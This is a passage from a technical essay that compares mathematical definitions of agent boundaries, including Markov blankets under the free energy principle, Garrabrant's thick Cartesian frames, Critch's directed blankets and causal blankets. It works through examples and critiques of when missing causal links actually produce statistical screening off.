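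- **Independence of whole histories.** The path of the inside over some period is independent of the path of the outside, given the starting state and everything the blanket did during that period. This is a path blanket.

A lamp in a window can be both a structural blanket and a path blanket between two people even though its present state does not screen one off from the other. Suppose the lamp is randomly on or off each minute, and a person indoors and a neighbour across the street each write down what it did in the previous minute. Neither person affects the other, so there are no direct causal links between them and the lamp is a structural blanket. Their latest notes always agree, but the lamp's present state doesn't help predict either note, so the notes still share one full bit of information given that state. Given the lamp's whole record, they share none, so the lamp is also a path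 blanket.

If the inside and outside have no direct links, their histories are independent given the blanket's full history. Once that history is known, the blanket can be treated as a known input to two otherwise unconnected systems. Any remaining uncertainty about the inside comes from its own random fluctuations, which are independent of those outside. This argument doesn't require a steady state.

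Screening inside from outside requires the split between sensory and active states, so these labels are more than a biological metaphor. Suppose a single blanket variable responded to the sum of an internal and an external state. Its path would then be a collider, so knowing the sum and the external state would reveal the internal one. Beck and Ramstead write the blanket's flow as one function of the inside, the outside and the blanket, which permits such a variable. Friston's equations rule it out because no flow in them depends on both internal and external states.

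The step from missing links to independence at one moment is much less secure. It is valid in a causal graph without loops, where Pearl's recipe applies. Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues (2022), in *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium*, show that it is also valid for many systems at thermal equilibrium. There, the probability of a state falls exponentially with its energy, and if no part of the energy depends on inside and outside together, the energy is a sum:

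$$E = E_{\text{int}}(\mu, b) + E_{\text{ext}}(b, \eta)$$

Here b stands for the sensory and active states together. The exponential of a sum is a product, so once b is fixed, the probability splits into one factor for the inside and one for the outside.

At equilibrium, though, every change is as frequent as its reverse. Systems driven away from equilibrium, such as living things, can have circular currents that carry influence across the blanket and back. Aguilera and colleagues computed the probabilities exactly for small networks of six two-valued units with no direct links between inside and outside. The information shared across the blanket was zero at equilibrium and tended to grow as the connections became less symmetrical and the networks moved further from equilibrium.

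Proponents accept that missing causal links don't by themselves guarantee a blanket. Friston and colleagues derive the independence of inside and outside given the blanket at a single moment, but only by restricting "solenoidal" flow, the part of the motion that circulates among equally probable states. In *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets* (2022), a reply to earlier work by Aguilera and others, Heins and Da Costa agree that the relation between causal links and blankets is not straightforward, but argue that missing links probably do produce blankets in systems with very many variables and few connections. Aguilera and colleagues regard this as speculation so far. A blanket also doesn't imply missing links, because a system can be fine-tuned so that inside and outside are independent given the blanket even though every state affects every other. *Some interesting observations on the free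 energy principle* (2020), by Friston, Da Costa and Parr, excludes such cases from the principle.

Showing that a cell interacts with its surroundings only through its membrane gives good grounds for a path blanket. But the path blanket adds little to the causal graph it was derived from, and using it requires a complete record of what the membrane did. The claim that the membrane's present state screens off the cell from its surroundings is stronger and needs separate evidence. Beck and Ramstead, who work with paths, say that systems with the right causal structure do not generally have a blanket in their steady state.

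### What proponents value in it

One attraction of the definition is that it applies at any scale. Hipólito, Ramstead and colleagues (2020), in *Markov blankets in the brain*, use it for single neurons, columns of cortex and networks of brain regions, and argue that no scale is privileged. For a pair of neurons, they take the conductance of the receiving cell's ion channels as the internal state and the conductance of the sending cell's as the external state. The voltages of the two cells form the blanket. This blanket is not the cell membrane and need not form a surface in space. When a researcher injects current into a neuron, Hipólito and colleagues count the current as a sensory state and the researcher as the external state.

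Blankets can also nest, as cells do in organs and organs do in animals. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) uses nested blankets to describe how small agents combine into larger ones with larger goals. The counterpart in Cartesian frames is the subagent, but using it requires knowing both agents' options, while nesting a blanket requires only more variables.

The definition also needs no prior notion of agency. Garrabrant assumes that the agent is free to choose, whereas the equations above contain only states and rates of change. Hipólito and colleagues stress that "sensory" and "active" are "simply names for statistical constructs". Any agency would have to emerge from the dynamics. In *Life as we know it*, Friston tried to demonstrate this with a simulated soup of particles that attract, repel and chemically influence one another at short range. After the soup settled,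 he took the eight most densely connected particles as the internal states and used Pearl's recipe to find their blanket, which formed a layer around them much like a cell membrane.

One can in principle test a proposed blanket by measuring the information that the inside and outside share given the blanket. If it is clearly above zero, the proposal is wrong. Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?*, ran this test on simulated chemical patterns, and his proposed blanket failed. Such tests can't refute the free energy principle itself, which is mathematics about what follows if a system has a given blanket. Friston and colleagues call the principle almost tautological and compare it to the principle of least action in physics, which doesn't predict how any particular ball will fly until someone supplies the details.

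### A property of the model or of the world

Bruineberg and colleagues think this literature confuses the map with the territory. They accept Pearl blankets, which belong to the scientist's map. But they object that writers establish a Pearl blanket and then draw conclusions, such as where an organism's mind ends, that require a Friston blanket, a boundary the system would have even if nobody modelled it.

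Bruineberg and colleagues' main example is the simulated soup. Friston applied the recipe to a table of which particles influenced which, then coloured the particles according to the result. The table recorded chemical influences but omitted the mechanical forces between particles, and Bruineberg and colleagues find no justification for this. Friston also decided in advance how many particles would count as internal. The layer of blanket particles is unsurprising in a dense soup with only short-range forces, because a particle's neighbours in the graph are its neighbours in space.

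They also use the knee-jerk reflex to show that a blanket may not match the boundary between an agent and its environment. A doctor's hammer can make the spinal neurons fire, and so can a command from the patient's brain. If the brain's command is the internal state, the spinal neurons are its child and the hammer is a co-parent, so the recipe places the hammer in the patient's blanket, just as it placed the weather in the umbrella's. Choosing the spinal neurons as the internal state doesn't help, because the leg's movement is then the child and anyone else who might kick the leg is a co-parent. The graph does not distinguish causes that belong to the agent from other causes of the same effect.

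A finer graph would change the answer again. The hammer hits a tendon, not the neurons, so adding the tendon would remove the hammer from the blanket. But one could keep adding closer causes until the blanket consisted of chemicals at the nearest synapse. In practice, scientists stop at the level of detail their data support, and brain scans that average over many neurons can't support a graph of single neurons.

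Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that proponents face a dilemma. They can keep Pearl's concept, which is sound but doesn't determine where agents really end, or they can add assumptions about what the world is like, in which case their philosophical conclusions depend on those assumptions rather than on the blanket itself. Agents may still have real boundaries, but the equation for a blanket can't establish one without a defensible choice of which variables to include and which of those are internal.

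In *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, a commentary on Bruineberg and colleagues' article, Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) accept the distinction but deny that it is sharp. A researcher can start with a blanket as a mere tool and gradually add detail about the system, such as how a cell produces its own membrane. As the model becomes more specific about mechanisms, the researcher gains more reason to think that its boundary corresponds to something real. Bruineberg and colleagues would count this detail as an extra assumption, but Seth and colleagues think it is often part of the explanation, and that the blanket still contributes by specifying which parts of the model concern the boundary.

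This is a reasonable account of how scientists come to believe in the things their models describe. It also concedes a good deal, since Seth and colleagues set aside the literal reading, on which a blanket is a physical boundary, and their argument now depends largely on the evidence about the membrane. Ramstead and colleagues are similarly modest, saying that the free energy principle starts from a stipulated definition of a thing and is not a claim about what things really are.

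Some recent papers make the distinction from the start. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026) treats the wall, rim and handle of a cup as its blanket. It separates the mathematical property from Friston's reading of it as a physical surface, and its derivations do not depend on that reading. *A Matter of Time* (2026) presents a theory that grounds a system's agency in how the system organizes, measures and controls itself. It uses Markov blankets to redescribe such systems, and explicitly rejects the inference that anything with a blanket is alive or an agent.

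## Definitions that join a split with screening off

A Markov blanket has a part that represents a skin or a sensor, which a Cartesian frame lacks, but it leaves out what the agent could have done. Several later definitions combine the two. They differ mainly in what they take as given and in whether they define independence in terms of possibilities or probabilities.

### Thick frames

Garrabrant later called boundaries with nothing in the middle "thin" and proposed a thick version, in which the inside and the outside overlap. He illustrates it with a plane that has a region marked on it. A state of this world assigns a smoothly varying number, such as a temperature, to every point. The inside is the region, the outside is the rest of the plane, and both include the region's edge. An inside state and an outside state can be combined only if they agree along the edge. Once the numbers on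 the edge are fixed, any inside state that fits them can be combined with any outside state that fits them.

Let B be the set of boundary states. For each boundary state f, let A|f be the inside states that agree with f, and E|f the outside states that agree with it. Then the set S of all states of the world is

$$S = \sum_{f \in B} (A|f) \times (E|f)$$

The sum collects the combinations for each f into one set. If there is only one boundary state, the sum has a single term and S = A × E, which is the strict factorization of a thin frame.

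The eight umbrella worlds form a thick frame with the weather reading as the boundary. The inside consists of the reading and the umbrella, and the outside of the weather and the reading. Each side has four states, so pairing them freely would give sixteen combinations, but in eight of these the two sides would contain different readings. For each reading, two inside states pair with two outside states, so the formula gives 2 × 2 + 2 × 2 = 8 worlds.

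A thick frame therefore amounts to a separate table for each boundary state. The formula doesn't specify whether the agent or the environment picks the table, but each case corresponds to an operation on Cartesian frames. If the environment picks it, the result is a product of frames, and the agent can observe the boundary state, as with sensory states. If the agent picks it, the result is a sum, and the agent controls the boundary state, as with active states. The thick frame is symmetric between agent and environment, and Garrabrant acknowledges that his framework cannot yet express the direction in which information flows.

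### Possible and probable independence

Garrabrant stresses that independence here concerns what is possible. Researchers in other fields had already studied the same condition. Constantinou and Dawid (2015), in *Extended Conditional Independence and Applications in Causal Inference*, call it variation conditional independence and write it as

$$R(X, Y \mid z) = R(X \mid z) \times R(Y \mid z)$$

where R(X | z) is the set of values X can take when Z has the value z. In database theory it is a "multivalued dependency", which *Integrity Constraints Revisited* (2018) defines by a swap. Whenever two rows of a table agree on the shared columns, the table must also contain a row that combines the inside of one with the outside of the other. A database designer can then store the inside and outside in two smaller tables and rejoin them without losing or inventing any rows.

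Screening off implies this condition when the variables are discrete. If B screens off the inside from the outside, then given B, the probability of an inside state and an outside state occurring together is the product of their separate probabilities. If both probabilities are above zero, so is their product. So for each boundary state, every inside state that can occur with it can occur alongside every outside state that can occur with it, and the worlds of positive probability form a complete rectangle.

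The converse fails because a rectangle depends only on which probabilities are above zero. Suppose half of all days fall in a wet season, when it rains 9 days in 10, and half in a dry season, when it rains 1 day in 10. A person who never checks the weather takes an umbrella out of habit on 9 days in 10 in the wet season and 1 in 10 in the dry season. All four combinations of umbrella and weather occur, so the thin frame is intact. But umbrella and weather share about 0.32 bits of information because the season affects both. A Markov blanket between them would have to include the season, even though the person neither senses it nor acts on it. Garrabrant draws a similar conclusion about agents in general and suggests that the history of an agent's development may belong to its boundary.

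The two kinds of independence coincide when every row of a table is equally likely. *Applications of Information Inequalities to Database Theory Problems* (2023) cites a 1987 result by Lee that such a table has full rectangles exactly when the conditional mutual information is zero. For example, if umbrellas in the sun are impossible and the other three worlds are equally likely, the rectangle is not full, and umbrella and weather share about 0.25 bits of information.

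*Approximation and Dependence via Multiteam Semantics* (Durand, Hannula and colleagues, 2015) defines both kinds of independence for tables. The first kind can be checked on a table that lists every combination that occurs, without repeats, and it requires only that certain rows be present. A thick frame describes this kind of table. The second kind needs a log with a row for every day, so that common combinations appear many times, and it requires the numbers of repeated rows to be in the right proportions. A Markov blanket describes this log.

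Despite this difference, Constantinou and Dawid show that both kinds obey the same basic rules. For example, if Y is irrelevant to X once Z is known, so is anything computed from Y. They also combine the two kinds, as in a medical example where the variables are a treatment, a patient's recovery, and a "regime" that records whether researchers observed the treatment or imposed it. Recovery has a probability, but the regime does not, because somebody chooses it. They can then state that recovery depends on the treatment in the same way whether doctors chose it as usual or researchers imposed it, though they warn that this is usually unrealistic. A Cartesian frame with probabilities added to its environment would need statements of this mixed kind, because its agent's options would still have no probabilities.

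### Conditional orthogonality

Garrabrant describes the two sides of a thick frame as "conditionally orthogonal" given the boundary. He says he is using the term loosely, and its exact definition in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* is stronger than the formula for S. That definition starts from a factorization of the worlds into basic coordinates. The history of a variable X, given that Z = z, is the smallest set of coordinates that meets two conditions: the set determines X among the worlds where Z = z, and learning z creates no connection between the coordinates in the set and the remaining ones. X and Y are orthogonal given Z if, for every value of Z, their histories share no coordinates.

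The second condition deals with colliders. *Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two separate coin tosses. The history of the first toss normally contains only that toss, but it contains both tosses once someone knows that the results match.

The main theorem about factored sets is that X and Y are orthogonal given Z exactly when Z screens X off from Y in every probability distribution that makes the basic coordinates independent. One such distribution makes all worlds equally likely, so orthogonality guarantees full rectangles, meaning that for each value of Z, every value of X that can occur with it can occur together with every value of Y that can.

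However, full rectangles don't guarantee orthogonality. Suppose the basic coordinates are umbrella and weather, and the frame's agent either matches the weather or goes against it. All four combinations of the agent's choice and the weather are possible, but whether the umbrella suits the weather has both coordinates in its history, so it is not orthogonal to the weather. The two can therefore be statistically dependent. If the person takes the umbrella on 80% of days regardless of the weather, it suits the weather on 80% of rainy days but only 20% of sunny ones.

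Orthogonality therefore depends on a single underlying factorization, which Garrabrant had stopped expecting to find by the time he proposed thick frames. The formula for S doesn't depend on one, so it is the safer definition of a thick frame, though it rules out less.

### Critch's directed blanket

Critch's work on living systems prompted Garrabrant's proposal. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch defines a boundary as an "approximate directed Markov blanket", which includes both direction and degree. He wants a concept that AI safety researchers can use.

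He treats the world as a Markov chain, in which the next state depends on the past only through the present state and may be partly random. At each moment, the complete state of the world splits one-to-one into internal (μ), active (a), sensory (s) and external (η) parts, so the split is a strict factorization. The parts don't have to be regions of space. Active states are the features of the boundary that the inside mainly controls, and sensory states are those that the outside mainly controls.

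Two quantities measure how far the boundary falls short of perfect separation:

$$\mathrm{Infil} = \operatorname*{Agg}_{t \ge 0}\; I\big(\mu_{t+1}, a_{t+1};\ \eta_t \,\big|\, \mu_t, a_t, s_t\big)$$

$$\mathrm{Exfil} = \operatorname*{Agg}_{t \ge 0}\; I\big(s_{t+1}, \eta_{t+1};\ \mu_t \,\big|\, a_t, s_t, \eta_t\big)$$

Infiltration is the amount by which knowing the present external state would improve a prediction of the next internal and active states, if the present internal, active and sensory states were already known. Exfiltration is the amount by which knowing the present internal state would improve a prediction of the next sensory and external states, if the present external, active and sensory states were already known. "Agg" stands for some way of combining the values over time, such as an average or a maximum. The choice can matter a great deal because one brief puncture hardly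 changes a cell's average over a long life but may determine the maximum.

If the person in the original umbrella example relies only on the reading, infiltration is zero. Suppose instead that on half of all mornings, chosen at random, the person looks out of the window and takes the umbrella exactly if it is raining. On the other mornings the person follows the old habit. The chance of taking the umbrella now depends on both the reading and the weather:

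| | Reading of rain | Reading of sun |
|---|---|---|
| **Rain** | 90% | 60% |
| **Sun** | 40% | 10% |

If the reading is the only sensory state and the person carries nothing over from day to day, infiltration is about 0.083 bits each morning. Counting the view from the window as a sensory state would make it zero, so the measure depends on a prior choice of which states count as sensory.

When both measures are zero, the inside and the outside affect each other only through the boundary, as in Friston's equations. But Critch's definition does not require a steady state. Memory also does not count as infiltration, because the formula for infiltration holds the present internal state fixed. A person who acts on a memory of last week's rain is using information that is already part of that state.

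### Leaks as prediction errors

Critch connects these measures to choice through a decision rule, a function that takes the present internal, active and sensory states and returns probabilities for the next internal and active states. The rule ignores the external state, so Critch concludes that it can describe the system without error only if infiltration is zero.

One of the error measures he suggests gives a more exact result. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average penalty, in bits, for predicting with the wrong probabilities. If r is the decision rule and p gives the true probabilities, then at each step

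$$\min_{r}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\mu', a' \mid \mu, a, s, \eta)\,\big\|\,r(\mu', a' \mid \mu, a, s)\big)\Big] = I(\mu', a';\ \eta \mid \mu, a, s)$$

where a prime marks the next state. The smallest error that any decision rule can achieve is therefore exactly the infiltration at that step. For the person at the window, the best rule that uses only the reading predicts an umbrella with probability 80% after a reading of rain and 12% after a reading of sun. Its average error is the same 0.083 bits. Any other rule does worse, so a small error shows that the boundary is nearly intact, while a large one may only mean that somebody picked a poor rule.

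A rule can predict foolish behaviour accurately, so a low error doesn't mean that the system chooses well. But Critch also requires a living system to act in ways that keep its rule accurate. An animal that walks off a cliff will soon die and no longer behave as any rule for animals predicts. Critch defines a matching "situation rule" for the environment, which fits well when exfiltration is low and the surroundings remain hospitable.

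The decision rule also helps him distinguish a boundary crossing from a violation. His example is two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, that open their membranes to exchange DNA. Material crosses both boundaries, but if each organism's own decision rule led it to open, neither has violated the other's boundary. Infiltration measures only how much came in, so it cannot show whether the organism let it in.

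### A frame extended in time

Critch says his formalism is much like a Cartesian frame extended over time, with the agent divided further into an interior and a boundary. The resemblance can be made exact if neither side depends directly on the other and nothing happens by chance. A decision rule and a situation rule then generate one complete history from a given starting state. Using the decision rules as rows, the situation rules as columns and the histories as worlds gives a Cartesian frame. Different rules can produce the same history if they differ only in circumstances that never arise. The frame therefore has the repeated worlds that observation requires, even though the state at each moment splits one-to-one.

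But a frame includes every rule the agent could follow, while infiltration and exfiltration depend only on what the system and its surroundings actually do. They measure a single cell of this table, or a single pair of rules if chance is involved.

Garrabrant agrees with much of Critch's approach but finds the one-to-one split of the boundary into active and sensory states especially unrealistic. Both sides, or neither, may control some features of a boundary. He would define the active part as the smallest part that carries all the information flowing out, and the sensory part as the smallest that carries all the information flowing in. The two could overlap. Critch replies that one could assign each feature to the side that controls it more, using the Shapley value, game theory's method for dividing credit among contributors. This would produce a clean split, but a feature would count as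 fully active even if the inside controlled only 51% of it. Garrabrant also sees the boundary as belonging to both the agent and the environment, whereas Critch counts all of it as part of the organism.

Critch finds his picture of the world very similar to Friston's, but says he cannot tell from Friston's writing what counts as a decision, an inference or an action, so he built his definition on Pearl's causal models. He also rejects the assumption that living systems minimize free energy, for three reasons: many organisms settle for what is good enough, organisms can bargain with one another to save energy for other goals, and systems persist because they keep themselves working as decision makers, not because they avoid surprise. The second reason does not seem to apply, because variational free energy is a statistical quantity that an organism can't save for other uses.

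### The memory objection

A person can remember a phone number without hearing it, seeing it or dialling it. This is hard to reconcile with a blanket defined at a single moment, as Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal blankets*. If the blanket's present state b screens the inside off from the outside, then

$$I(\mu; \eta) \le I(\mu; b, \eta) = I(\mu; b) + I(\mu; \eta \mid b) = I(\mu; b)$$

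The inequality holds because extra knowledge can't reduce information, and the last step holds because the blanket makes the conditional term zero. So the inside can't share more information with the outside than it shares with the present state of its senses and actions. An old memory that still matches the world, but that the person is neither sensing nor acting on, would break this limit. The matching notes about the lamp in the window also break it, since neither note shares any information with the lamp's present state.

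Parr, Da Costa and colleagues (2021) reply in *Memory and Markov Blankets* that the paradox rests on a misunderstanding of steady states. In their account, the blanket is a property of the distribution that a system settles into once it has forgotten where it started. To talk about a memory, one has to refer to an earlier event, such as hearing the number. This means conditioning on a past blanket state b₀, and the blanket need not hold again until the effects of b₀ have faded:

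$$p(\eta, \mu, b) = \lim_{\tau \to \infty} p(\eta, \mu, b, \tau \mid b_0)$$

Here τ is the time since the event. They tested this on a simulated system with one internal, one blanket and one external variable. They started it in its steady state, except that the blanket's value was almost exactly known, as if somebody had just observed it. The inside and the outside then came to share information that the blanket's current value did not explain. This information rose and fell in shrinking peaks and eventually disappeared. Stronger random fluctuations made it disappear sooner. Weakening the circulating part of the motion made each peak longer but lower. They regard all memories as temporary departures of this kind, even those that last for years.

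The simulation shows that a system with a steady-state blanket can have some memory, but the limit on information still applies to the steady state. For someone who doesn't know b₀, the dependencies that different past events create must cancel out exactly, and in ordinary memories they generally don't. The people watching the lamp renew their shared memory every minute, so their notes agree however long the system runs, and the system never settles into a state where the lamp's present condition screens one note off from the other. Parr and colleagues restrict their argument to systems whose steady state has a blanket, so it gives no reason to think that a system with a working memory has such a steady state.

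### Causal blankets

Rosas and colleagues avoid the problem by defining the interface through prediction. They start with a system already divided into two parts, X and Y, such as an agent and its environment, and derive the sensory and active variables from the statistics of both parts.

To find the active variable, one sorts the possible pasts of X into groups. Two pasts x and x′ belong together if they always lead to the same predictions about what Y will do next:

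$$x \equiv x' \iff p(y_{t+1} \mid x, y) = p(y_{t+1} \mid x', y) \quad \text{for all } y,\ y_{t+1}$$

where y is the past of Y. The active variable records only which group the actual past belongs to. It is the smallest summary of X that retains everything relevant to Y's next step. Sorting the pasts of Y in the same way, by what they predict about X, gives the sensory variable. The two variables together form the causal blanket. They resemble the smallest parts that Garrabrant wanted, but they can't overlap in the way he allowed, since the active variable depends only on X and the sensory variable only on Y.

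In the umbrella example, let X be the person and Y the weather together with the reading, so that Y has four possible states each morning. The original person responds only to the reading, so the four states fall into two groups, and the procedure identifies the reading as the sensory variable without it being labelled as one in advance. If the person sometimes looks out of the window, all four states lead to different probabilities, so the sensory variable is all of Y. Critch's measure treats the view from the window as a leak through a fixed boundary, whereas a causal blanket includes the view in the boundary. The active variable is trivial in both cases because the umbrella has no effect on later weather or readings.

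Memory is no longer a problem, because X can retain anything from its past and the active variable includes only what affects Y. The construction doesn't require a steady state, or that the future depend only on the present. If the system follows a step-by-step version of Friston's equations, and each part actually responds to every variable in its equation, the construction recovers Friston's sensory and active states. But if some relevant variables are unobserved, it identifies what is useful for prediction, which may not cause anything.

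Rosas and colleagues prove that every two-way split has a causal blanket, and only one, apart from relabelling. The result is convenient but makes the existence of a blanket uninformative. The left and right halves of a stone have one too. What varies is how well the blanket accounts for the relation between the two parts, and they measure the remainder with a synergy term:

$$I\big(X_{t+1};\ Y_{t+1} \,\big|\, \text{past of } X,\ \text{past of } Y\big)$$

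The synergy term is the information that the two next steps share even when both pasts are fully known. Suppose a new coin toss every morning decides whether two neighbours both take umbrellas or both leave them at home. Neither neighbour's past helps predict what the other will do, so the causal blanket between them is empty, but the synergy term is one bit because their choices always match. Critch's measures, infiltration and exfiltration, would both be zero here, so they would not detect the connection.

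If the synergy term is always zero, the causal blanket screens the whole history of X off from the whole history of Y, which makes it a path blanket. Rosas and colleagues think that if the term is large, an agent sensing and acting on an environment is a poor description of the system. The two parts may behave as an integrated whole, or the measurements may be so far apart that influences pass back and forth between one and the next. A researcher would have to measure more often to tell which explanation is right.

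### The quantum version

In quantum theory, the state space of a system is a Hilbert space, and physicists divide a system by factorizing this space. Fields, Friston and colleagues (2021) do so in *A free energy principle for generic quantum systems*. They take an isolated system U and write

$$\mathcal{H}_U = \mathcal{H}_A \otimes \mathcal{H}_B$$

The symbol ⊗ is the quantum counterpart of ×. The combined system can be in any pairing of a state of A with a state of B, or in a superposition of such pairings. The paper states that the boundary represents this decomposition into A and B, not a surface in space. The boundary is therefore a factorization of the state space, as in a thin frame.

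They also require A and B to be separable, or not entangled, so that each has a definite state of its own. The entanglement entropy measures how far a joint state is from being separable. For two quantum bits, it is zero if both are definitely 0, and one bit if they are in an equal superposition of "both 0" and "both 1". The condition is closer to plain independence than to screening off, because it doesn't hold any third variable fixed. Interaction gradually entangles the two parts, so the boundary lasts only while the interaction is weak and not too much time has passed.

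Separability narrows the choice of factorization but doesn't determine it. Two quantum bits can be relabelled, much as umbrella and weather can be replaced by weather and whether the two match. This can turn an entangled state into a separable one without any physical change. Fields and colleagues don't give a rule for choosing the division between A and B. Their assumption of "free choice" concerns how A measures the boundary and divides it into sectors.

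The interface consists of the yes-or-no measurements that A and B make on each other. One can picture it as a row of quantum bits that A and B each alternately write and read, so that A's actions are B's sensations and vice versa. This row belongs to neither side, whereas Garrabrant's thick boundary belongs to both. The paper also uses Chu spaces, as Cartesian frames do, but to describe how an observer gives meaning to measurements rather than to define the observer's boundary.

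Fields and colleagues hold that ordinary, non-quantum information exists only at the boundary, so a system has to store its records there. A remembered phone number would then be part of the blanket, and the memory objection would not apply to it. The system would have to keep using energy to protect the record, because the environment acts on the same boundary and could overwrite it.

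## Whether a boundary is found in the data or chosen

Garrabrant explicitly leaves the choice of a Cartesian frame to the user. Friston, by contrast, argued in *Life as we know it* that if the parts of a system influence one another only at short range, distant parts must be independent given what lies between them. Markov blankets would then already exist in the system, and anyone with good enough measurements could find them. Readers can check this argument by hand in a system with three variables.

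### Three variables in a row

Suppose an outside state η influences a middle state b, which influences an inside state μ:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\dot{\eta} &= -\eta + \omega_\eta \\
\dot{b} &= -b + \eta + \omega_b \\
\dot{\mu} &= -\mu + b + \omega_\mu
\end{aligned}
$$

Each variable decays towards zero at rate 1, and each coupling has strength 1. The fluctuations ω are independent and have covariance 2, which corresponds to a diffusion constant of 1. The system is roughly like outdoor air warming a wall and the wall warming a room, with no heat flowing back.

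The system settles into a steady state with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. If J is the matrix of coefficients in the equations, the covariance matrix Σ satisfies JΣ + ΣJᵀ + 2I = 0. With the variables in the order η, b, μ, the solution is

$$
\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1/2 & 1/4 \\ 1/2 & 3/2 & 7/8 \\ 1/4 & 7/8 & 15/8 \end{pmatrix}
$$

The outside and the inside have a covariance of 1/4. If the middle's present value screened one off from the other, knowing that value would reduce the covariance to zero. But

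$$
\mathrm{Cov}(\eta, \mu \mid b) = \frac{1}{4} - \frac{(1/2)(7/8)}{3/2} = -\frac{1}{24}
$$

which is a correlation of about −0.04. So although the outside affects the inside only through the middle, the middle's present value is not a Markov blanket.

The minus sign arises partly because the room's temperature carries information about the wall's past that the wall's present temperature does not. Suppose we know how warm the wall is now and then learn that the room is unusually warm. The room takes time to heat up, so the wall was probably warmer a little while ago and has been cooling since, which suggests that the air outdoors is cold.

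The leak is small in this example, but it grows with the strength of the coupling:

| Coupling | Correlation between outside and inside | Correlation given the middle's present value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 | −0.003 |
| 1 | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| 2 | 0.33 | −0.21 |
| 4 | 0.39 | −0.44 |

At a coupling of 4, conditioning on the middle's present value strengthens the correlation between the ends. All four systems have the same causal graph, so we can't tell from the graph alone whether the middle is even approximately a blanket.

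The two sides are exactly independent given the middle's whole history, so the middle is a path blanket. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026), which relates the free energy principle to a theory of consciousness, uses this version of the condition.

The middle's present value can also screen exactly. Let the influences run both ways with a coupling of 0.5. (With a coupling of 1 in both directions, the variables would grow without limit.) The inverse of the covariance matrix is then

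$$
\Sigma^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1/2 & 0 \\ -1/2 & 1 & -1/2 \\ 0 & -1/2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}
$$

In a Gaussian distribution, a zero in this matrix means that two variables are independent given all the others, so the ends are independent given the middle. But they are no longer independent given the middle's history. The middle now responds to both ends, so its path is the kind of collider that Friston's equations exclude, and given that path up to the present, the ends have a correlation of about −0.05. A researcher could therefore find a boundary between the ends in either system and miss it in the other, depending on which definition of a blanket they used.

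### How often missing links produce a blanket

The same problem arises when all four of Friston's kinds of state are present. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2021) constructs a linear system with one state of each kind and no direct links between inside and outside. The paper's figures imply that inside and outside still have a correlation of about 0.15, given the sensory and active states. The paper also constructs a system in which inside and outside affect each other directly but are independent given the sensory and active states. This required setting some of the couplings to about −0.08, a solution of a fifth-degree equation.

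*Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* limits the principle to systems that have both missing links and a blanket, a condition that can be met by ruling out certain circulating flows. But Biehl and colleagues showed that under a version of this restriction, sensory states cannot affect the inside directly. Influence has to pass along a chain from outside to sensory to active to inside, which makes "sensory" an odd name. Friston and his co-authors reply that such chains may be common where forces act at short range, as in a simple cell, and that a less restrictive form of the equations lets sensory states act on the inside directly.

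The restriction to systems with both properties may exclude most living things. In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) examined weakly coupled linear systems, the simplest that can be out of equilibrium. They found that the blanket condition and the required limits on circulating flow hold only in a very narrow range of cases. Those cases lack the usual asymmetries between perception and action, such as light from a tree affecting an eye far more than the eye affects the tree. In the three-variable example too, the symmetrical system has a blanket at a single moment, unlike the one-way system. Aguilera and colleagues expected the conditions to hold no more often in nonlinear systems, because the parts of those systems are usually more entangled.

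In *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, Heins and Da Costa derived an exact condition. Let H be the inverse covariance matrix, and let Q be a matrix that describes the circulating part of the motion. If a linear system has no direct influence from inside to outside, then

$$
H_{\eta\mu} = 0 \iff \sum_{i \neq \eta} Q_{\eta i}\, H_{i\mu} = 0
$$

Each term is the circulation between the outside and a variable i, multiplied by the statistical link between i and the inside. A blanket exists only if these terms add up to zero. In the one-way system with a coupling of 1, the terms are 24/109 and −20/109, which add up to 4/109, so there is no blanket. In the two-way system nothing circulates, so every term is zero.

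This is why they suggest that large systems usually have blankets. If both circulation and statistical dependence are local, most of the terms will be zero. They acknowledge that this depends on what real systems are like. The assumption that statistical dependence is local is also close to the conclusion, since H already records which variables are independent given the rest.

Friston, Heins and colleagues proposed a more general "sparse coupling conjecture" in *Stochastic Chaos and Markov Blankets* (2021). It holds that in a broad class of large systems, any two variables are independent given the rest unless each directly influences the other. In the one-way system, this would make the outside independent of the middle given the inside, even though the outside drives the middle. A three-variable example can't refute a conjecture about large systems, but it shows that large size would have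 to remove a dependence that one-way influence can produce in a small system.

That paper's main example was a pair of coupled Lorenz systems, which are standard equations for chaotic motion. Friston, Heins and colleagues approximated the steady state by a Gaussian and found a blanket in the approximation. Aguilera and colleagues later simulated ten million trajectories of the original equations and found that inside and outside shared information given the blanket. Using the same method, they found almost no shared information when they removed the coupling between the two systems. Friston, Heins and colleagues had made no error, because they had claimed a blanket only for the approximation. But the example shows that a simplified model can have a boundary that the system itself lacks.

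Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Weak Markov Blankets in High-Dimensional, Sparsely-Coupled Random Dynamical Systems*, agrees that exact blankets should not be expected, since real systems exchange material with their surroundings. He calls a blanket "weak" if the condition holds for most pairs of inside and outside variables, and offers a proof that almost all sufficiently large systems with a steady state and several timescales have a weak blanket. Ramstead and colleagues conclude from this line of work that blankets are rare in small systems but ubiquitous in large ones, including most physical systems.

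"Most pairs" is a weak requirement, however. Suppose an inside has 1,000 variables, and each is a copy of a different outside variable that is independent of the others. Then 99.9% of the pairs are independent, but the inside contains complete information about the outside. Sakthivadivel also sketches a more general argument that two coupled systems with no blanket between them would mix until they had the same statistics, so any two systems we can tell apart must have a blanket between them. But in the one-way example, the inside has a variance of 15/8 and the outside a variance of 1, so they are easy to tell apart even though the middle's present value doesn't screen them off from each other.

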